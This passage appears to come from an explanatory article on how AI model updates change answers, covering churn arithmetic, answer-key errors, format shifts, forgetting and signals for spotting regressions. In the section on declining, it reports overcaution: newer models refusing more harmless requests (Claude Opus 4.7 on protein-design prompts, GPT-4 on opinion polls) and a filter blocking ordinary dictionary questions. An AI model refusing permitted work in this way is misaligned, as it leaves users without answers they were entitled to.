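| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

(Some changes are off by a point because of rounding.) A drop of 133 points turns a mark of 620 into 487, so if the pass mark is 600, the same essay now fails. Yet the new version's marks correlate slightly more strongly with the human marks than the old version's did, so it is no worse at telling good essays from bad ones.

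The earlier Nova model graded far more strictly than the human markers, and the update corrected this. Sonnet 4.5 had come close to the human standard, but Sonnet 4.6 moved further away from it. On a measure of agreement that is sensitive to such shifts, where 1 is perfect, Nova rose from 0.18 to 0.33 and Sonnet fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

The correlation can stay stable even if two versions rank the essays differently, since each may misjudge different essays. Across all 12 models, disagreements about particular essays accounted for 14% of the variation in marks, almost as much as differences in severity (17%). Sunkavalli also accessed all the models through one hosting platform, so the software around the weights may have caused part of the shifts.

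### The right content in the wrong format

In an automatic test, a change of format can look like a change of ability. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 easy programming problems and asked for the code only. In March, 52% of its answers ran and passed the tests, but in June only 10% did. The June version had added the marks that chat windows use to display code neatly, and a computer can't run code with these marks around it. Once the researchers removed all such extra text, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%.

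The update was a severe regression by the first count and an improvement by the second. Each count matters to different users. Software that ran GPT-4's code automatically stopped working, while someone who copied the code from a chat window got better programs.

A change of format can also look like progress. When GPT-4 answered questions by searching Wikipedia through the software framework LangChain, its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the paper's example, the March version had found the right answer but didn't present it in the format LangChain required, so the user got an error message. Some of the gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than better answers.

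An answer can change by as little as a capital letter. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, its compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% in the June version because that version capitalised the first letter.

### From answering to declining

Chen and colleagues also put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the models. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. The share of sensitive questions GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%.

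A model's answers can change without it knowing more or less. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 requests about protein design to 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. They scored how well each model's refusals separated harmless requests from those with possible dangerous uses. Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than the earlier versions and was no better at spotting the risky requests, which suggests that it refused more of the harmless ones.

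Updates can make models more or less cautious. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refused fewer requests than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more.

A refusal may come from the service around the model. Weidener and colleagues attribute the Claude refusals they recorded to this service rather than to the model's weights, because nearly all of them carried the same safety-policy code. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, encountered a similar filter when they asked Claude Fable 5 which dictionary meaning a word had in a sentence. The filter blocked 297 of 4,861 questions, and most of the blocked ones came from two source texts. Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 94% of the blocked questions correctly, so they were not unusually hard.

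A model may also decline to answer because it is unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model declined to answer 52% of the questions and o4-mini only 1%, so the share of wrong answers fell from 75% to 26%. The share of right answers also fell, from 24% to 22%, which on its own looks like a slight regression. Of the questions it answered, the newer model got 46% right, compared with 24% for o4-mini. These totals don't show whether the newer model knew less, since it may have declined some questions it would have answered correctly.

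### When the answer key is wrong

An apparent regression can also result from an error in the answer key. Philippov and colleagues had three professional dictionary editors review 363 suspicious questions in their word-meaning test. One question concerned the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The existing key defined "study" as the activity of investigating, but the editors agreed that it meant the written report. If an old version of a model chose the activity and a new version chose the report, this correction would be scored as a regression under the existing key.

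The editors changed 211 answers in the key and removed 56 questions. The researchers then marked GPT-5.5's existing answers again, against the revised key. Of its roughly 400 apparent errors, 190 turned out to be right, and only 5 of its right answers turned out to be wrong. Its accuracy rose from 91.8% to 95.6%.

This result is probably biased in GPT-5.5's favor. The editors saw only questions on which at least six of eight GPT-5.5 configurations disagreed with the key, so they had little chance to find errors that GPT-5.5 and the key shared. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the selection, did almost as well, with 177 of its apparent errors becoming right and 17 of its right answers becoming wrong.

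A faulty answer key can reverse a comparison. SANDWiCH, an older specialised program, scored 86.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 85.4% under the test's original key. Correcting the key changed their scores to 85.2% and 95.6%. Someone who replaced SANDWiCH with GPT-5.5 and used the original key would have seen a loss of about one point instead of the actual gain of about ten.

Some questions have no answer that could go in an answer key. The editors removed 29 questions because each editor chose a different meaning, and another 27 because at least two editors found no suitable option. If two versions of a model answer such a question differently, the change is neither a correction nor a regression.

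### When the facts change

An answer key can also be right when researchers write it and wrong a few years later. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five widely used tests of factual knowledge. In one, the key still lists China as the world's most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. A model version whose training data ends later may switch from China to India and be marked wrong. This change does reflect added knowledge, but the old version's answer was also right when the researchers wrote the key.

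Jiang and colleagues studied only test questions whose answers can change over time. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the answers in the answer keys were out of date, depending on the test. On 8% to 24% of these questions, the eight models gave an up-to-date answer that was marked wrong because the key was outdated. The figures are approximate because the researchers found the current answers with an automatic web search, and about one in ten of the results they checked by hand was wrong.

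The paper suggests that newer models lose more points to outdated answer keys because they more often give current answers. Its figures for the Llama family don't support this, since Llama 3.1 lost fewer points to outdated keys than Llama 2 did on four of the five tests.

A model's answer also depends on the text it is given. One of the five tests, BoolQ, can supply a passage with each question, and some of these passages are outdated. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the current facts more often than the old answer key, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passages, they matched the old key more often, by 12.2 points. So an update that makes a model rely more on the text it receives could bring back outdated answers, even if the model still knows the current ones.

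## How likely is the new answer to be the right one?

Suppose the woman with the thyroid question learns that, on medical questions like hers, the old version was right 80% of the time and the new one is right 85% of the time. On questions where the two versions disagree, as they do on hers, the new one is usually right less than 85% of the time. The 85% figure is an average over all the questions, including the many on which both versions give the same right answer.

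### The arithmetic of changed answers

Let *c*, *r* and *w* be the shares of all questions on which an update brings a correction, a regression or a wrong-to-wrong change. If every question has exactly one right answer, the churn *d* and the gain in accuracy *g* are:

*d* = *c* + *r* + *w*

*g* = *c* − *r*

Adding the two equations removes *r*, and subtracting the second from the first removes *c*. This gives:

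*c* = (*d* − *w* + *g*) / 2

*r* = (*d* − *w* − *g*) / 2

Suppose the two versions give different answers to 15% of the questions, and 2% of all questions change from one wrong answer to another. If accuracy rises by five points, corrections make up (15 − 2 + 5) / 2 = 9% of the questions and regressions make up (15 − 2 − 5) / 2 = 4%.

| | Out of 100 questions | Share of the 15 changed answers |
|---|---|---|
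| Correction | 9 | 60% |
| Regression | 4 | 27% |
| Wrong-to-wrong change | 2 | 13% |
| Right both times | 76 | – |
| Shared error | 9 | – |

The new version is right on 60% of the changed questions, compared with 85% overall. On the 85 questions where the answer stayed the same, it is right on 76, or 89%. A changed answer is therefore a reason to trust the new version less than usual, but a much stronger reason to distrust the old version, which was right on only 27% of the changed questions.

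### When nobody has the answer key

An auditor can measure churn by putting the same questions to both versions, and may be able to take the gain from published test scores. The share of wrong-to-wrong changes is harder to measure because it requires knowing the right answers, but it can only vary within limits.

If there are no wrong-to-wrong changes, the new version is right on (*d* + *g*) / 2*d* of the changed questions. If there are no regressions, it is right on only *g* / *d* of them, because the remaining changes are all wrong-to-wrong. With a churn of 15% and a gain of five points, the new answer therefore has a 33% to 67% chance of being right, and the old answer has a 0% to 33% chance. Wrong-to-wrong changes are impossible on yes-or-no questions, so the chances there are exactly 67% for the new answer and 33% for the old one.

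Corrections outnumber regressions whenever accuracy has risen, so when a more accurate version disagrees with its predecessor, the new answer is more likely to be right than the old one. But it may still be wrong more often than right. By the formula for *c*, the new version is right on more than half of the changed questions only if the gain in accuracy is larger than the share of questions with wrong-to-wrong changes. If that share were 6% instead of 2%, there would be seven corrections, two regressions and six wrong-to-wrong changes per 100 questions. Among the changed questions, the new answer would be right 47% of the time, the old one 13%, and neither 40%.

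On the thyroid scenarios of Effraimidis and colleagues, Gemini's total of right answers rose, yet only three of its seven changed answers were right.

When the gain is small, the two accuracy scores alone say almost nothing about a changed answer. In the example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* with accuracies of 90% and 91%, where the churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%, the new answer's chance of being right has these limits:

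| Churn | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 40% | 53% |
| 19% | 53% | 53% |

At 19% churn, the two models' errors do not overlap, and there are ten corrections for every nine regressions. The lower limit rises again above 10% churn because a wrong-to-wrong change can only happen on a question that both models get wrong, and there are few of those when churn is high.

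### Easy questions and unfamiliar fields

The same arithmetic applies when a model revises its own answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) points out that when a model's initial accuracy is high, changing a small share of its right answers to wrong ones can cancel out the gain from correcting a much larger share of its wrong answers.

In the example with 80% and 85%, the new version loses 4 of 80 right answers (5%) and corrects 9 of 20 wrong ones (45%). If the same rates held on easier questions, of which the old version got 95% right, the update would lose about 4.8 right answers per 100 questions and correct only about 2.3 wrong ones. At these rates, gains and losses would be equal if the old version got 90% right. The new version will probably lose a smaller share of the old version's right answers on easy questions. Still, a changed answer is more suspicious if the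 old version rarely made mistakes on that kind of question. Cacioli also found losses concentrated among the questions the old version usually got right, though regression to the mean explains part of that.

All these percentages are averages over a class of questions, so the gain used in the formula has to be measured on the class that includes the user's question. If accuracy in the user's own field has fallen, as Qwen3's did in law, the formula gives the old answer a higher chance of being right. With a churn of 15%, wrong-to-wrong changes on 2% of all questions and a loss of four points, the new version would be right on 30% of the changed questions and the old one on 57%.

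*gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, a blog post by the AI data company Toloka, reports a test of models on 711 office workflow tasks that checked only whether the database ended in exactly the right state. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7 and 4.0 points below GPT-5.5 in the two comparisons at equal thinking effort, though it beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of similar abilities. A customer who relied on the public tests would have favoured the new version's answers on tasks where the old one did better.

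The gain can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026), models graded how well a passage answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. With one prompt, the model chose a grade directly. With the other, it rated how well the passage answered a list of questions, and a program turned these ratings into a grade. The table shows how often the grade matched the human assessors' grade on a set of queries from 2019.

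| Update | Direct grading | Grading by questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |
| Llama 3-8B to Llama 3.1-8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% |

When GPT-5 mini changed a grade, the old grade was more likely to be right with the first prompt and the new grade with the second. Random variation is unlikely to explain shifts this large. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test three times with Gemini models at temperature zero, the share of matching grades varied by less than 0.1 points.

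Newer models may also have narrower weaknesses, which overall scores can miss. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic search to find questions that successive GPT and Mistral models answer wrongly. Errors were spread widely in older versions but formed fewer, tighter clusters in newer ones, some in specialised topics such as the hyperfine splitting of atomic energy levels. The study did not count how many individual answers changed between versions, so it is only weak evidence about regressions.

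### Regressions in small open models

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured regressions in updates of the Llama, Vicuna and Phi models. They trained each version further on every task before testing it. In one of the tests, PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways to do something practical would work. Because there are only two options, both versions' accuracy and the negative flip rate over all questions are enough to calculate how often a changed answer is right.

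| Update | Accuracy on PIQA | Regressions | Corrections | New version right when answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 59.0% to 74.7% | 7.8% | 23.4% | 75% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 74.7% to 78.8% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 62% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 74.7% to 75.5% | 9.9% | 10.7% | 52% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | 74.9% to 74.8% | 11.6% | 11.5% | 50% |

Llama 2 gave a different answer from Llama 1 on 23% of the questions. On those questions, choosing between the two answers at random would have been as accurate as always choosing Llama 2's.

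Echterhoff and colleagues found more regressions where the overall gain was smaller. This is partly arithmetic, because at a given churn, a larger gain means fewer regressions. A weak old version also has few right answers to lose. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems. Phi 1.5 regressed on 2.0% of all problems, the lowest rate of the four updates, but those were 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved, the highest share of the four.

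At least some of the regressions were avoidable. The researchers trained the new version again and had it imitate the old one wherever its own next-token prediction was wrong. For Llama 2, this cut the regressions on PIQA from 11.6% to 7.6% and raised accuracy to 79.3%.

*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 models that were further trained to reason at length with the models they came from. It uses two mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Regressions averaged between 6.1% and 16.0% of all questions, depending on the model. The paper presents these losses as occurring despite better overall performance, but the model with 16.0%, S1.1-1.5B, got worse on all three tests. Among the eight models that improved on all three, regressions averaged between 6.1% and 11.2%. One of these, OpenR1-Qwen-7B, rose from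 42.5% to 56.6% on a set of olympiad problems. On 9.2% of all the problems in the set, it was wrong where the earlier model had been right, so it must have corrected the earlier model on 23.3%.

Li and colleagues also saved eight snapshots, or checkpoints, during each of six training runs of their own. They call it "temporal forgetting" when the model answers a question correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the last one. This happened on 6.4% to 56.1% of the questions, depending on the run and the test. By the paper's definition and in its results, these figures are shares of all questions in a test, although the abstract describes them as shares of the final errors. As shares of the final errors, they would range from 17% to 75%.

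The highest figures all come from GPQA Diamond, where guessing inflates them. The test has four options per question, so a model that guessed afresh at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once and 25% right at the last checkpoint. Its temporal forgetting would be 65% from guessing alone. On the two mathematics tests, where lucky guesses are rare, the range is 6.4% to 29.8%. Even these figures are higher than one would expect for a single update, because a question counts if any earlier checkpoint got it right.

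### Correcting for lucky guesses

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such guesses from the count. They examined nearly 30 pairings of a model with a type of later training, using 12 multiple-choice tests.

Their correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of *k* options at random. For every lucky guess there are then *k* − 1 unlucky ones, so the share of lucky guesses is the share of wrong answers divided by *k* − 1. A lucky guess becomes an apparent regression if the model gets the question wrong after the training. If *a* is accuracy, the researchers estimate the share of such regressions as:

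chance regressions = (1 − *a* old) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *a* new)

They subtract this from the observed regressions. Suppose accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70%, with regressions on 10% of the questions and no corrections. Chance then accounts for 0.2 / 3 × 0.3 = 2%, which leaves 8%. The paper gives about 6% for the same example, which does not follow from its formula.

The correction can also be too small. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time both before and after the training, and answer the same questions without guessing each time. It would guess on the other 26.7% of the questions. If it guesses afresh the second time, 5% of all questions will go from right to wrong (26.7% × ¼ × ¾), but the formula removes only 1.3%, because it gives questions on which the model had guessed the same chance of going wrong later as any others.

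One of the researchers' own results suggests that the remaining error is small for strong models. They suspect that training barely changed one large model, INTELLECT-2. After the correction, its losses were 1.3% of the questions and its gains were 1.4%. Most of the other models lost several times as much, so guessing is unlikely to explain most of their losses.

The correction for guessing matters more for weak models. In the study by Li and colleagues, SmallThinker-3B lost 21.7% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, where it was right only 28% of the time. By the formula, lucky guesses account for about 16 of those 21.7 points.

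### Which fields lose and which gain

The table below shows Harmon and colleagues' corrected figures for three models, as shares of all questions in each field. The first two share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained to follow requests (instruction tuning), and the other was trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The third is a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained further on mathematical texts.

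| Field | Llama, instruction tuning (lost / gained) | Llama, reasoning (lost / gained) | Qwen2.5-Math (lost / gained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3% / 19.3% | 3.3% / 35.0% | 7.5% / 4.3% |
| Logic | 10.9% / 17.0% | 4.8% / 28.9% | 9.8% / 11.9% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% / 15.1% | 6.4% / 19.3% | 14.4% / 3.2% |
| Liberal arts | 7.6% / 9.8% | 9.4% / 10.3% | 20.0% / 1.6% |
| Knowledge | 20.6% / 10.8% | 11.7% / 10.8% | 9.8% / 9.9% |
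| Culture | 25.3% / 3.9% | 29.0% / 2.8% | 17.8% / 6.9% |
| All fields | 10.8% / 11.4% | 9.3% / 15.4% | 12.9% / 6.3% |

Instruction tuning barely changed Llama's overall score, but how often its changes were corrections depended on the field. When tuning switched an answer between right and wrong, the switch was a correction 73% of the time in mathematics and only 13% of the time in culture.

The names of the fields are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of just two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films, and "Knowledge" includes a task that asks the model to count objects. The researchers also grouped tests that showed similar losses and gains, so the grouping itself creates some of the contrast between fields. The contrast is still a good reason not to assume that a gain in mathematics applies to questions on other subjects.

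These comparisons also differ from the updates that chatbot users experience. Most compare a base model, which the public rarely uses, with a finished product. Only the base models' prompts included worked examples, so the difference in prompts may account for some of the changes.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, made a similar comparison with much stronger models that customers had to switch between. In July and August 2026, they asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, with the same settings. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following precise instructions).

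They counted a question as reliably improved or regressed if its share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, adjusted for testing many questions at once.

| Test | Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 5.4 to 5.5 | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
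| | 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 5.4 to 5.5 | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| IFBench | 5.4 to 5.5 | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| | 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| | 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison had both improvements and regressions. In the six where accuracy rose, there were 1.4 to 2.8 improvements for each regression. Random sampling cannot explain these changes, because the same procedure found practically no reliable changes when Xu and Wu shuffled the individual answers to each question between the two versions.

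The totals of 12% to 24% are only a little below the 21% and 28% that Cacioli found in small open models. But Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models get right only some of the time. They rejected several popular tests, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, because they had too few such questions. On ordinary questions, these models probably change their answers less often.

The improvement shares also don't measure the chance that a new answer is right. A question counts as improved if the model's accuracy on it rises from 20% to 45%, even though the model still gets it wrong more often than not. And these figures don't include changes from one wrong answer to another.

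GPT-5.6 Sol's two losses to GPT-5.5 need some caution. Omni-MATH contributed only 100 problems, of which 9 improved and 15 regressed. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 31% of the time, so these problems are weak evidence about olympiad mathematics in general. On IFBench, the drop shrank from 3.9 points under strict scoring to 0.04 under looser scoring that tolerates small deviations in format.

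Many of the changes did not last. On Omni-MATH, 23% of the problems changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 15% differed between the first and the last version, so the second update must have at least partly reversed many of the first update's changes. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern during training, when answers to olympiad problems switched back and forth between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next. A user who loses a good answer in one update may therefore get it back in a later one.

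### Why later training spoils right answers

A language model uses the same weights to answer many different questions, so training that adjusts them for one purpose can disturb unrelated answers. Researchers have studied this in neural networks since the 1980s and call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

Harmon and colleagues found milder losses than that name suggests. The losses depended partly on the amount of new training. LIMO, which learned from only a small set of reasoning examples, lost 2.6% of the questions and gained 6.2%. The breadth of the examples may matter too. OpenThinker3-7B, which learned from several fields, lost 8.4% and gained 9.7%, while a model of the same size that learned mainly from programming problems lost 17.7% and gained 6.7%. Larger models generally lost less. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the model with 3 billion weights lost 13.0% of the questions after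 instruction tuning, and the one with 32 billion lost 8.4%. But no single factor explained all the results, and the models differed in several ways.

Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of the old and new versions in three pairs of models, but this did not reliably help keep the old answers. In one case, the averaged model often repeated words or phrases and gave no final answer.

An updated model can also stop giving the right answer even though it still has the knowledge behind it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, newer models sometimes graded less accurately because they read the grading criteria too strictly, overweighted one aspect or relied on matching keywords.

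Harmon and colleagues saw something similar when they read individual answers. Some models trained on programming put their answer inside a piece of code, where the scoring software could miss it. Others replied with a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. The programming models' losses looked large with ordinary chat prompts but were much smaller when the prompt included worked examples, so the models could still produce at least some of the missing answers.

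## Can anything tell a correction from a regression without an answer key?

The arithmetic of changed answers gives odds for a whole class of questions, but the woman with the thyroid question wants to know whether her one changed answer is a correction or a regression. She might look for clues in how confident the new version is, how far its probabilities have moved from the old version's, what probability another model assigns to the answer, or what happens when she asks again.

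### Confidence and drift

Sheng and Lu, whose study supplied the blue whale example, tested whether such clues can predict regressions. They examined five updates, each within one model family: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They added Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case, because accuracy rose by 29 points on average and the two models are hardly comparable. All the models have about 7 to 9 billion weights. Sheng and Lu tested them on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP).

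The simplest clue is the new version's confidence. In a multiple-choice test, this is the probability of the option it chose. For a written answer, it is an average over the tokens:

confidence = average of log *p* new(token)

Other clues compare the versions. Likelihood drift measures how much more probable the new answer is under the new version than under the old one:

likelihood drift = average of [log *p* new(token) − log *p* old(token)]

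If the new version typically gives its own tokens a probability of 80% and the old version gives them 40%, the drift is log 2, or about 0.69. Token-level divergence also takes into account the tokens that the model could have chosen but didn't. At each step, it compares the two versions' probabilities *p* and *q* for the 50 most likely tokens:

divergence = sum of *p* × log(*p* / *q*) over these tokens

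The result is zero if the versions agree completely. If one version gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and the other gives each 50%, the result is 0.37.

The researchers scored each clue by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the clue rates a randomly chosen question with a regression as riskier than a randomly chosen question without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect clue scores 1.

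A clue can score well just because it overlaps with the new version's confidence. To measure what each clue adds, Sheng and Lu took the questions that the old version had answered correctly and compared two statistical models, one that predicts regressions from confidence alone and one that also uses the clue. They fitted both models on four fifths of these questions and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. The clue's added value is the difference in AUROC between the two models.

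On multiple-choice questions, confidence was hard to beat. It scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro and 0.65 to 0.74 on GPQA, and the other single-version clues added little. Drift helped more often on hard mathematics and programming:

| Test | Confidence alone | Change when likelihood drift is added | Updates with a gain of at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 | 1 of 5 |
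| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 | 3 of 5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 | 3 of 5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 | 4 of 5 |

The results vary most on HumanEval, which had few regressions to predict. The largest gain there was for Gemma, where confidence alone did worse than guessing.

No clue was best for every update, even within one test. For Qwen2 to 2.5 on MATH, likelihood drift slightly lowered the AUROC, but the distance between the two versions' internal states raised it by 0.135. Combining several comparisons rarely beat using the best one alone. Sheng and Lu suspect that the type of answer matters. A multiple-choice answer is one decision, which confidence describes well, whereas a program can look fluent throughout but fail because of one line.

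Most chatbot users can't calculate any of these clues, because they require the models' token probabilities or internal states, and drift also requires running both versions on the same text. A user can only ask the chatbot how sure it is. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) tested this stated confidence on trivia questions from TriviaQA. On a scale from 0 to 1, models rated the right answer only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an alternative one made about twice as much difference (0.114). On questions a model had got wrong, it tended to rate its own answer higher. If the woman asks the new version to rate both thyroid answers, the newer answer therefore has an advantage whether or not it is right.

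### A doubtful new answer does not make the old one right

The score of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro applies only to questions the old version answered correctly, and selecting those requires an answer key. Across all questions, the same measure of confidence scored 0.59 to 0.63. Low confidence suggests the new answer is wrong, but the old answer may have been wrong too.

The drop is more informative when split up. The score over all questions is a weighted average of two comparisons. The first compares regressions with answers that stayed right after the update, and the second compares them with questions the old version got wrong. The study reports the first comparison and the average, which is enough to calculate the second.

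| Update | Against right answers that survived | Against all other questions | Against the old version's errors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2 to 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The new version's confidence therefore hardly distinguishes regressions from questions the old version already got wrong. Those questions include ones the update corrected, on which the new version is probably more confident, and ones the new version still gets wrong, on which it probably isn't. The woman needs to know how well confidence separates corrections from regressions when the answer has changed, and Sheng and Lu do not report this.

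The size of the divergence between the two versions' option probabilities mainly shows that the answer has changed, which anyone can see by comparing the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a measure of this divergence scored 0.94 to 1.00 among the questions the old version got right. But every changed answer on those questions is a regression, and a changed answer nearly always comes with a large divergence. Over all questions, where a large divergence may also indicate a correction, the measure scored 0.67 to 0.77.

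The old version's confidence has the same weakness. On MMLU-Pro, updates were more likely to replace right answers with wrong ones when the old version had been less confident. The score was 0.74 to 0.84 among right answers, but only 0.53 to 0.59 over all questions. In the boundary case, Llama 2 to Llama 3, the pattern reversed even among right answers, and the update mostly replaced those that Llama 2 had given with higher confidence.

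The earlier example of an update that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% shows how much a moderately good clue can help. Per 1,000 questions, that update produces 90 corrections, 40 regressions and 20 changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose low confidence flags 60% of the wrong new answers and 30% of the right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.7.

| Changed answers | Number | New version right | Old version right | Neither right |
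|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Not flagged | 87 | 72% | 18% | 9% |

(The shares don't always add up to 100% because of rounding.) The flag is useful for deciding which new answers to check. But among flagged answers, the new one is still right slightly more often than the old one, so going back to the old answer would lower accuracy on average.

### Sending risky questions back to the old version

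A company that still runs the old version can send some questions to it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* mentions earlier methods that choose between the old and new predictions case by case, or blend them. In a simple form of this, Sheng and Lu had the old version answer the 10% of questions with the highest estimated risk of regression and the new version answer the rest.

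Each question sent back can repair a regression or undo a correction. The paper reports the share of regressions repaired and the overall change in accuracy, from which the number of lost corrections follows:

| Update and test | Regressions repaired | Corrections lost | Change in accuracy (points) | Expected change if a random 10% went back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 12 of 45 | About 16 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
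| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 | −1.8 |

All three trials used a clue that compares the versions, and all three did better than random choice. Only one did better than always using the new version. Its 1.8-point gain amounts to three programming problems, the difference between five repairs and two losses. If repairs and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time.

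Confidence was the better trigger in the first trial, where it caught 18 of the 45 regressions, but it caught none in the Gemma trial. Sheng and Lu also picked the clues after seeing the results. A company would have to pick a clue beforehand, using questions with known answers, and could not assume it would work for the next update.

### Checking the answer against another model

A model can be confidently wrong, and its own probabilities then give no warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model's probabilities instead. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the researchers record how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. They summarise the result as cross-model perplexity:

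perplexity = exp(−average of log *p* second(token))

For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the second model gives that token. If the probability is 50%, the perplexity is 2, and if it is 2%, the perplexity is 50. In the paper's example, Llama 3 answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5 gives "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity is high, which indicates a likely error.

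The researchers formed 15 pairs from seven small models and tested how well the measure picks out wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy, which measures how widely that model's probabilities are spread. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K (0.62 against 0.58), and on TriviaQA the first model's entropy did better.

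Gorbett and Jana also compared cheaper and more expensive ways of using the second model, for pairs in which it was at least five points more accurate than the first. Asking it outright whether the answer was correct barely beat guessing on three of the four tests. Letting it answer the question itself and checking whether the two answers matched worked best on MMLU and GSM8K:

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA without supporting text | GSM8K |
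|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Compare the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Ask the first model ten times and measure how far its answers vary | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Gorbett and Jana did not test a model's direct predecessor as the second model, though it would be a convenient choice. In all their pairs, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. They expect the method to weaken when the second model is less accurate, as an old version usually is. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy, the AUROC on TriviaQA with supporting text was 0.42, worse than guessing. Their closest test to using an old version had Llama 3 with 8 billion weights check Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. This worked well on MMLU (AUROC 0.82), but the older model was also much larger and more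 accurate.

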